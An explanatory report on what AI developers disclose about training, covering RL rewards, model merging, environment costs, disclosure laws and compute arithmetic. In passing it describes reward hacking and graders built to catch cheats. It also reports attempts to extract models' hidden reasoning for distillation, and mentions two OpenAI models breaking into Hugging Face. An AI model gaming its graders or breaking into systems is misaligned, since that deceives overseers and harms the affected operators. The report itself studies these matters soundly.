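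The reward for honesty shows how much can depend on an unpublished number. A judge sorts each answer by whether it is correct and whether the model sounded confident. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, confident errors get the largest penalty, and declining to answer is neutral. Microsoft AI gives this order but not the values. Suppose a confident correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a confident error costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering confidently whenever

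$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer confidently if it is more than 50 percent sure, and with $c=3$, only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Both values fit the published description, but they would produce models that behave quite differently.

The largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, of which 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 updated the model. Generation took so many chips because the model writes each rollout one token at a time, and a rollout can be as long as 128,000 tokens. The 768 chips trained on whichever rollouts were finished instead of waiting for the slowest. They made five updates before sending new parameters to the generating chips, and discarded any rollout written by a copy of the model more than 40 updates old. The oldest rollouts tended to come from the hardest problems, which take longest, so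 the engineers lowered the learning rate slightly as the limit on rollout length increased.

Training compute depends on both the number of chips and how long they ran. Microsoft AI does not say which of the runs was the largest job or how many days any of them took. Readers can therefore compare the size of the RL cluster with the 8,192 chips used in pre-training, but they can't work out whether RL took a small or large share of the total training compute.

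Microsoft AI merged the three specialists by fine-tuning one model on their saved rollouts. Science and contest programming supplied 56 percent of the examples but 89 percent of the tokens, because those examples contain long reasoning. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33 percent of the examples and only 2 percent of the tokens. The company found that it should balance the mixture by number of examples, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness. A short final RL run improved safety and style. It had to include some science and coding, because the model's reasoning otherwise slowly got worse.

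### Kimi K3's nine teachers

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 by merging nine specialist models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter analysis of the technical report and released code. To control effort, Moonshot set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any rollout that exceeded it. Training began with the largest budget, which Moonshot gradually reduced to produce the models that use less reasoning effort.

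The nine specialists then acted as teachers for a single student in multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In Microsoft's method, the merged model imitates text that the specialists wrote. In Moonshot's, the student writes its own rollouts, and one teacher, chosen to match the domain and effort level, evaluates every token. The reward is based on the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, within limits. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.6/0.2)\approx1.1$ and the student learns to use the token more. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the log-ratio is about −1.4 and the student learns to use it less. Because the student writes the rollouts, it gets feedback on situations that its own mistakes lead to, which may never occur in a teacher's writing.

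Other developers have published similar methods. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes five specialists for different kinds of coding work, which the company trained separately and then merged by on-policy distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. Its method compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Moonshot's compares their probabilities only for the token the student wrote. Merging is one of the better documented parts of RL, but it requires good specialists, which get their abilities from their training tasks and graders.

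Moonshot reports that training and evaluation together created 51,219,741 sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which the model runs commands. These came from 1,505,678 disk images, or about 34 sandboxes per image. The total doesn't show how many training rollouts there were, because evaluation accounts for an unknown share. It may also include copies, since the system can copy a finished sandbox so that a grader can examine it without disturbing the original.

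Moonshot documents the engineering behind that number well. It moved from containers to virtual machines because agents were crashing the operating system that the containers shared. The model can spend about 98 percent of a sandbox's lifetime generating text, so the software pauses the virtual machine during that time. Pausing takes 133 milliseconds and resuming takes 49. Moonshot also reports that it keeps an RL experiment with a million-token context within a few hundred GPUs by generating rollouts and updating the model on the same chips. It helps that much of K3's attention mechanism needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the text, and that the software moves cached data that no longer fits on the GPUs to ordinary memory. The GPU figure is for one experiment, so it doesn't show how much compute all nine teachers took.

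Open Source For You reported that Moonshot and the kvcache-ai project released the sandbox software, AgentENV, under the permissive MIT licence in July 2026. The newsletter's author looked through the software and found no code for RL itself. AgentENV starts, pauses and copies machines, and a separate program has to supply the tasks, score the results and update the model.

The newsletter describes some of the cheating that Moonshot designed its graders to prevent. In one set of tasks, the model has to speed up programs that run on GPUs. The grader compares the results with an expert's version and subtracts points for tricks such as storing the answer to an earlier input or calculating with less precision. Web development projects get no reward if they fail to build. Another developer could copy these rules, but would still need the tasks and the expert programs.

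### MiniMax and a gain with two explanations

The Chinese company MiniMax has published two posts on Forge, its RL system. The first, *Forge*, presents the design as a way to reconcile three aims that tend to conflict: processing many rollouts quickly, keeping training stable, and letting the model work inside any agent program. MiniMax used that version for its M2.5 model. The second post, *Forge V2.0* (December 4, 2026), describes the system behind the newer and much larger M4. MiniMax writes that the first version showed that it could train arbitrary agents, including "black-box" ones whose inner workings are hidden from the RL system. The second version extends this to a model with three trillion parameters, a context of one million tokens, and a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips).

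The new post, which reports about twice as many chips as Microsoft used in its largest RL run, adds evidence that RL now takes a very large amount of computing at some companies. The comparison is rough because accelerators differ in speed and a cluster may run several jobs at once. MiniMax also calls RL the "core engine" behind M4's gains. A description of the system can show how the company trained at this scale, but not how much of the improvement came from the system and how much from what the model practised on.

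The same problem is easier to see with M2.5. In the model card, MiniMax reports that its M2 series has improved faster than the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software projects. MiniMax names RL as one of the main reasons. The company had turned most of the tasks its employees do into hundreds of thousands of training environments, and over the same period it improved its algorithms, reward signals and infrastructure.

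One explanation for the gain is that many of the environments were a lot like the benchmark, so the model had practised fixing software. Another developer would then need similar tasks to get the same result, and the improvement might not extend to different kinds of work. The other explanation is that Forge made it possible to train for longer, or more stably, on tasks that competitors also have. Anyone who adopts the published method should then get much of the gain. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" of environments is consistent with both explanations. A breakdown of the environments by type would help to decide between them, and a run with the new tasks on the old system would help even more.

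Microsoft AI gives a similar detail for another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0, well behind most of the models it was compared with. The company says that its software training data had no environments aimed at terminal work, and that the score therefore reflects skills carried over from other tasks. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is true, it rules out targeted training on terminal tasks as an explanation of the score, which details about the algorithm could not do.

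### Why the tasks and graders matter most

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose far less about RL than Microsoft AI or Moonshot do. The introduction to the Claude Opus 5 system card has one sentence on post-training, and OpenAI's two paragraphs on GPT-6 Astra's training mention RL only briefly. These remarks confirm that a training stage took place but omit its methods, tasks and cost. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

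In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe what AI developers pay for reinforcement learning tasks and environments. They heard from 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell environments to them, half in calls and half in writing. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. At the usual prices per task, Microsoft's 265,617 verified coding tasks would cost between $53 million and $531 million, although its automated process was presumably much cheaper.

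A simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. The number of environments in a report is therefore a poor guide to how much training material the developer had, and so is Moonshot's count of 1.5 million disk images.

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as the most important sign of quality. Achieving it takes many rounds of testing. One researcher complained that many companies use AI to build copies of websites that are too buggy to use for training. A founder said that finding experts to write good tasks is not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Some contractors submit text written by a language model.

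A poor task also wastes computing power. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, of about $2,400 in compute per task during RL. This is more than most tasks cost to buy, so a developer that saves money on tasks can easily lose more in the training run. The update rule cannot correct for a poor task, because it raises the probability of whatever the grader rewarded. If the grader rewards a cheat, a better algorithm would learn the cheat more efficiently.

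The difficulty of the tasks also matters, and it depends on the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Microsoft AI's lower limit is much higher, at 10 percent, which means at least 13 successes in 128 attempts. The interviewees may use stronger models or harder tasks, and neither source includes an experiment comparing the two limits. A task set that suits one model may be too easy for the next, so repeating a run would require the order in which the model saw the tasks as well as a complete list of them.

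The interviews are imperfect evidence because the interviewees are anonymous and those who sell environments have a reason to call them the main bottleneck. Developers also still spend much more on computing than on environments; Barber and Denain put OpenAI's research compute spending at a projected $19 billion for 2026. But Microsoft AI, which was not selling environments, had a similar experience. It discarded or had to repair the great majority of its candidate coding tasks, and devoted much of its RL chapter to how it built and checked them.

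In open-ended work, the reward is hard to separate from the task. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for finance, law, consulting and operations, which the company made by applying RL to the open model GLM-5.3 Flash. A unit test cannot grade a legal chronology or an investment memo, so Paper Instruments argues that the developer has to design the reward for each task. It reports an average improvement of 4.1 points on six benchmarks. A general reward formula leaves out most of what the model learned from in such a run, because the standards for good work are in thousands of separate sets of grading instructions, and publishing them all would mean publishing much of the task set.

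Some developers release more. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect released with all the software used to train it. Prime Intellect also runs a public hub for environments and pays outside programmers to contribute to it. Other researchers can therefore check the software for the kind of mismatch that made Microsoft's early runs collapse, and read the hub's graders to look for ways to cheat them.

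Even the companies that supply environments for the largest commercial models may not know how developers use them. A developer can use an environment for RL, as a private test, or to produce successful rollouts for a model to imitate in fine-tuning. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much for producing examples, and the founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer".

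## Why companies withhold details and what the law makes them publish

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method in 2023, it cited competition and safety. Copyright lawsuits, contracts with data suppliers and attempts by rivals to copy models have since given developers more reasons for secrecy. Each reason justifies withholding some details, but together they still don't justify everything that companies leave out.

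### Competition, copyright and contracts

A good training recipe is expensive to find. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models to choose its data mixture, and a rival could skip much of that work by copying the published proportions. xAI, which develops the Grok models, made a similar argument in a lawsuit against a California law on training data, complaining that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

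This argument is strongest for data mixtures, filters and RL tasks, which another developer could use directly. It is weak for the electricity used in training, from which a rival would learn very little. Microsoft's long report omits that figure too. Shen and colleagues also think that disclosure could increase competition, because newcomers know little about which data gave a model such as DeepSeek's R1 its skill at mathematics. But more competition would hurt the leading companies, so they have little reason to disclose these details voluntarily.

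Copyright gives companies a different motive for secrecy, because publishing a list of the books a developer trained on would help their authors sue it. Shen and colleagues point out that obeying a disclosure law can expose a company to copyright and privacy claims far costlier than the penalty for disobeying it, so a company may rationally say as little as possible. This explains the secrecy well but is a poor reason for the public to accept it, since authors can't enforce their rights if they don't know that anyone used their work. Companies seem willing to make a general admission but avoid naming the works. Google, for example, acknowledges in its California disclosure that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it says it uses under licence or "pursuant to law".

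Suppliers of data and environments may also want confidentiality. A developer that pays four or five times the usual price for exclusive rights to an environment, as some of Barber and Denain's interviewees described, would not want to lead competitors to the seller. The European Commission partly accepts this argument. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) justifies limited disclosure of licensed data on the ground that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That makes sense for a newspaper that licenses its own archive, but less so for data from an intermediary, because the people who wrote the text may know nothing about the sale. Yet the Commission requires developers to name datasets from intermediaries only if they are already publicly known.

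### Misuse and distillation

Detailed instructions for training a model to find software vulnerabilities would help attackers as well as defenders, and so would some biology tasks and graders. This is a good reason to keep part of an RL task set private, but it doesn't justify withholding how much ordinary web text was used in training.

OpenAI applies the misuse argument to distillation in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 20, 2026. Distillation is an ordinary practice, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it cost-effective in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). OpenAI objects to developers who distill models without permission and release the result without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's models have protections against dangerous requests, but a copy may acquire their abilities without those protections. Anthropic makes the same argument in *Strengthening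 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

OpenAI is most concerned about its models' reasoning, which contains information missing from the final answers. Users see only a summary of it. To test how much more another model could learn from the full reasoning than from the summaries, OpenAI recorded an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained one copy of another model on the summaries and a second copy on the full reasoning, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below, in percent, come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, and are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

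| Security test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The copy trained on the full reasoning scored higher in all four comparisons. RL widened its lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 points to 9.8 but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after RL, and the copy trained on summaries led by 18.0 to 13.6. These results suggest that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, but they don't show that it prevents copying. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not.

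OpenAI also reports that its models' reasoning is now much harder to extract. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI omits the share of legitimate requests it blocks by mistake, while Anthropic puts its own share below 0.1 percent.

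Even if OpenAI is right, its argument covers only a model's outputs and reasoning. A company that wants to copy Astra needs Astra's answers and would have almost no use for the number of tokens OpenAI trained it on. OpenAI also has a commercial interest. In the same post, it supports tighter controls on chip exports and a law that would let the US government sanction foreign companies for extracting capabilities.

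Restrictions on distillation could also affect some of the most open developers. On the day of the post, new terms took effect that forbid customers from using OpenAI's models to write, grade or select training data for a competing model. But *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects newsletter article whose author works on Olmo, describes distillation from closed models as a long-standing grey area. The Olmo models, which are among the best documented, were trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models.

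Disclosure could even help OpenAI. Shen and colleagues suggest that companies would be less willing to break a rival's terms by training on its outputs if they had to disclose where their data came from.

### Reasons to publish

Microsoft presents openness about data as a selling point. In its launch post for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI calls its datasets "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and argues that a company can't fully understand a model, or credibly improve it, without knowing what shaped it. It also gives a technical reason for not distilling other companies' models, saying that a model that imitates another "is fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and is harder to steer.

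These reasons better explain why a company would train a model in a certain way than why it would publish 109 pages about it. Publishing that much does make the claims more believable to business customers, who may worry about copyright or about depending on another company's model. But Microsoft withholds the list of datasets, so only it can trace the data, and customers have to trust what it says.

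Chinese developers of open-weight models have a practical reason to publish some details. Other companies run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on their own machines, and they need to know its architecture to run it well. That would explain why Moonshot AI documents the model's architecture and software much better than its training data, which nobody needs in order to run the model.

### The duties in force in December 2026

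The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about their models, but only some of it concerns training.

| Duty | Who must comply | In force since | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, including open-source ones | August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | The European Commission's AI Office, since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
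| EU technical documentation, confidential | The same providers, with an exemption for some open-source models | As above | As above | As above |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | January 2026 | No designated agency; probably the attorney general | $2,500 per violation |
| California's SB 53, on safety | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |

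The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Its Annex XI lists what a developer must document and hand to the AI Office on request, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training compute and time, the known or estimated energy use, and the origin of the data. The AI Office can therefore obtain most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out of their public documents.

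Many developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by other means.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the regulator's approach until then as very cooperative. The Commission can also demand access to a model. It can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

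The EU has limited capacity to use its powers under the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The same article reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

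California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources, the approximate number of data points, any synthetic data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. An earlier draft required "a description", but legislators weakened the requirement after companies objected that it would expose trade secrets. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement through the state's general law on unfair competition. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that a company used a copyrighted book. xAI has sued to challenge AB 2013 as a seizure of trade secrets and as forced speech.

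SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which recommended more transparency about data acquisition, safety practices and testing before release. SB 53 covers the last two but requires nothing about training data. A company can comply with both California laws without publishing a parameter count, a compute figure or a description of its reinforcement learning.

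### OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra

Developers were slow to publish the EU summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found five when they searched in January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released new models since the duty began. OpenAI dated its summary for Astra September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible and a day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI was on time, because the Commission requires developers to complete the summary before release.

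The first fields cover the amount of data. For text, OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three boxes. The middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so its upper limit is ten thousand times its lower one. Microsoft would tick the highest box for its 30 trillion tokens, and so would a developer that used 300 trillion. OpenAI also ticked the highest boxes for images, which starts at a billion images, and for audio and video, which each start at a million hours.

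Companies must name large public datasets on the form, and OpenAI named only Common Crawl, as a source of text. It ticked images, audio and video in the same section but described those datasets only in general terms. In the question on licensed data, about whether the company has commercial agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other (see below)" instead of "Yes" or "No". That box appears nowhere else in its document. OpenAI explained that its "broad partnerships" may include access to private archives. Readers still don't know whether it paid for training data. It answered yes to a question about private data from other third parties, without naming any.

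The section on crawled websites is the weakest part of OpenAI's summary. In a footnote to its notice, the Commission says developers must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, and gives "example.com" as an example. OpenAI listed no domains, only categories such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". It could cite the notice's main text, which describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form", but a narrative could still have included names. The Commission also recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site, and OpenAI mentions no procedure for this in its summary.

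OpenAI named only one crawler on the form, GPTBot, and gave the period of collection as about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler can't have collected the earliest material. The dates may include older archives from other organisations, but OpenAI doesn't explain them on the form. It gives August 6, 2026 as the latest date for any training data, so whatever it added after May probably came from sources other than the crawler.

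The answers on user data are clearer. OpenAI ticked "No" for data from interactions with the model itself, which had not yet been released, and "Yes" for data from its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on its customers' conversations.

OpenAI disclosed more about synthetic data in the summary than in Astra's system card. It named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources, but did not name the "specialized internal and third-party models" it also used to produce examples of reasoning, coding and other skills. Nothing in the summary suggests that OpenAI lacked permission to use the third-party models. But it would have been useful to say whose they were, since OpenAI campaigns against unauthorised distillation.

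The form has no field for RL tasks or graders, or for the number of environments, the scoring rules or the length of an RL run. The Commission's notice extends the summary to data from every stage of training, including post-training, but it also protects "the precise manner" in which developers prepare data and train their models. It is unclear whether a model's own rollouts count as synthetic data. The closest OpenAI comes to describing RL tasks is in the field for other sources, where it wrote that it had worked with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". That might mean example answers, tasks or grading instructions, and the description doesn't indicate how much the project cost.

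Google's disclosure under California's AB 2013 is even less specific than OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI's form covers a single model, while Google's brief statement covers its generative AI services from Search and YouTube to Gemini. Yet Google's statement contains the admission about copyrighted material, which the EU form doesn't require and OpenAI's summary doesn't include. Of the three California disclosures that Shen and colleagues compared, Anthropic's is the most detailed and covers how the company acquired and processed data. OpenAI disclosed more on the standard EU form than in response to California's open-ended request, which it answered with a short statement in general terms.

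### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data tend to fail in three ways. They may require information that doesn't serve their purpose (the specification gap), lack the means to make companies comply truthfully (the enforcement gap), or produce accurate information that changes nothing (the impact gap). Astra's summary has all three problems to different degrees.

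Whether the disclosures are specific enough depends on who is reading. A novelist who wants to know whether Astra trained on her book needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. Neither the EU nor California requires this, and the categories of website that OpenAI discloses can't show whether a particular book was included. A researcher who suspects that benchmark questions leaked into the training data has the same problem. But the summary is specific enough for someone deciding whether to let OpenAI train on their ChatGPT conversations, because it confirms the practice and links to the controls.

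Shen and colleagues compare the enforcement of AI disclosures with that of food labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, but regulators later stopped the sampling. The EU is better placed to enforce its rules than California because it has a named regulator, large fines and a form that makes omissions visible. The AI Office could settle the question of the missing domain names without technical work by telling OpenAI whether categories are enough. Checking whether the answers are true is much harder. The AI Office can compare the token range with OpenAI's confidential documentation, but OpenAI writes that too. The Commission has also ruled out checking whether a developer used particular works, so a false answer about sources might come to light only through a lawsuit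 or an employee.

The impact gap is harder to judge after only three months. Shen and colleagues doubt that customers will punish bad data practices, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can and leave customers few alternatives. Companies can also adapt to a rule without improving their practices. After an American law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because listing it unnecessarily was less risky than leaving it out. OpenAI's list of the kinds of text in its training data ends with "and other text", a similarly safe phrase that doesn't identify what else the data includes.

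The field on synthetic data may have more effect. A developer that trained on a rival's commercial model would have to name the model or submit a false form. The rival would have a strong reason to look for evidence and could take any it found to the Commission, which accepts complaints from any person or company.

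## Working out compute, cost and origin from public traces

Anyone who knows a model's size and token count can estimate how much arithmetic its pre-training took, even if the developer never gives the total. The usual formula is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations.

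For MAI-Base-1, the pre-trained model that Microsoft AI developed into MAI-Thinking-1, this gives

$$6 \times (34.7\times10^{9}) \times (30\times10^{12}) \approx 6.2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training add about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. $N$ has to be the number of active parameters, because using all 962 billion would give 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 28 times too much.

Readers can also check that the parameter counts follow from the stated design, because Microsoft AI lists the model's dimensions. Each expert has about 47.2 million parameters, and each of 39 layers has 512 experts, which makes 942 billion. The attention layers, the ordinary layers, the vocabulary table and some smaller parts add 20 billion, for a total of 962 billion. A token passes through only 8 experts per layer, so it uses 34.7 billion parameters, including the 20 billion outside the experts. Both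 totals match the published figures.

### Checking the count against the hardware

The other way to estimate compute starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{GPUs} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for one chip, and utilisation is the share of it that goes into useful arithmetic. Microsoft's figures for lost time imply a pre-training run of about 510 hours, of which 459 were useful. If 8,192 GPUs did 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 459 hours, each one averaged

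$$\frac{6.2\times10^{24}}{8{,}192 \times 459 \times 3{,}600} \approx 4.6\times10^{14}$$

or about 460 trillion operations per second. The chip's rated peak is 2,500 trillion, so utilisation was about 18.5 percent. Microsoft AI reports about 20 percent.

Most of the gap comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Microsoft counts this work, which $6ND$ omits. With the published dimensions and texts of 16,384 tokens, attention adds roughly 8 percent to the arithmetic, raising the estimate to almost exactly 20 percent.

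All these numbers come from one company, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does make a single false figure unlikely. If Microsoft had trained on 15 trillion tokens and reported 30, the chips would have run at about half the stated utilisation, and the company would have had to falsify that number or the length of the run as well. The chips' peak speed also sets a minimum length for the run. The 2,500 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and Microsoft did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high. Even if all the arithmetic had run at the 8-bit peak, 8,192 chips would have needed about 42 hours.

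Glenn Lockwood published a similar check on a personal website. Lockwood derives the same 510 and 459 hours, and 3.76 million GPU-hours, but then gives a rate of 2.2 million tokens per GPU per second, when the correct rate is about 2,200. At 2.2 million, each chip would have run at more than 180 times its rated peak. Lockwood's conclusion that the run is consistent with 20 percent utilisation fits the correct rate, so the error is probably a slip in the units. Lockwood also gives the model's width as 6,652, although Microsoft's formula gives 6,656 for 78 layers. Outside checks also need checking, especially before anyone reuses their numbers in another estimate.

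### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a well-known estimate of training cost, $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

In January 2025, Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to test suspicions that DeepSeek had understated the cost, and found no evidence that it had. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with MAI-Base-1 and Apertus-70B, a Swiss model whose figures appear in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

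| | MAI-Base-1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 34.7 billion | 37 billion | 70 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 14.8 trillion | About 15 trillion |
| Compute by $6ND$ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours | 3.76 million | 2.66 million | About 6 million |
| Operations per GPU per second | 461 trillion | 343 trillion | About 290 trillion |
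| Rated peak used for comparison | 2,500 trillion (16-bit) | 1,500 trillion (8-bit) | About 1,000 trillion (16-bit) |
| Utilisation | 18.5% | 23% | About 29% |

All three results are plausible for large training runs, but the bottom row can't be used to compare the engineers' skill. DeepSeek and Microsoft both used a mixture of number formats, but DeepSeek's utilisation is calculated against the 8-bit peak and Microsoft's against the 16-bit peak. Microsoft's utilisation would be about half as high if it were calculated against the 8-bit peak.

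Epoch AI thought that DeepSeek's GPU-hours were, if anything, high for such a model. It attributed the low utilisation this implied to the difficulty of moving data between experts on different chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10 percent below DeepSeek's total, but a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing. GPU-hours are therefore better than dollars for comparing runs, since dollar figures also depend on the assumed price.

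The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's figure for the final run, but many readers mistook it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure also excluded the cost of developing the R1 reasoning models, although DeepSeek distilled one of them into V3 during post-training.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* suggests that pre-training experiments probably took another two to four times the reported compute, or roughly $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU hour. Tülu 3, a project the article's author worked on, fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a recipe, and DeepSeek's way of calculating the total would count only one of those runs. The article puts DeepSeek's running costs for a year, including staff, closer to $500 million.

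SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. These figures cover much more than one training run, so they don't contradict the $5.6 million reported for V3's. They also measure V3's cost poorly because DeepSeek shared the chips with the investment firm High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

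The misreading spread quickly. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported the GPU-hours accurately when V3 came out and concluded that a company could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is true of the final training run, if the company has already worked out how to train the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. According to CTV News, DeepSeek's claims of low costs prompted investors around the world to sell technology stocks in January 2025.

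Willison also made a fairer comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Both numbers cover a final training run, so they show that DeepSeek trained its model far more efficiently, but not that it spent an eleventh as much on research.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes a case in which an AI system fact-checked a sentence that gave DeepSeek-V3's training time as "2,788M" GPU-hours. The system correctly said that this was a thousand times too high, but it also wrongly called the $5.6 million training cost a community estimate that DeepSeek had not reported. The figure is in the introduction to DeepSeek's paper. A human annotator had labelled the sentence as right, but a final review agreed with the system because of the thousandfold error. The review did not mention the system's mistake about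 the cost.

### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens for a model such as GPT-6 Astra. According to *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch AI's database of AI models, the group prefers to count operations where it can, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation. Where it knows only the hardware, it uses the formula above. For example, OpenAI reported that one of its early image models took about 2,500 days to train on a single V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

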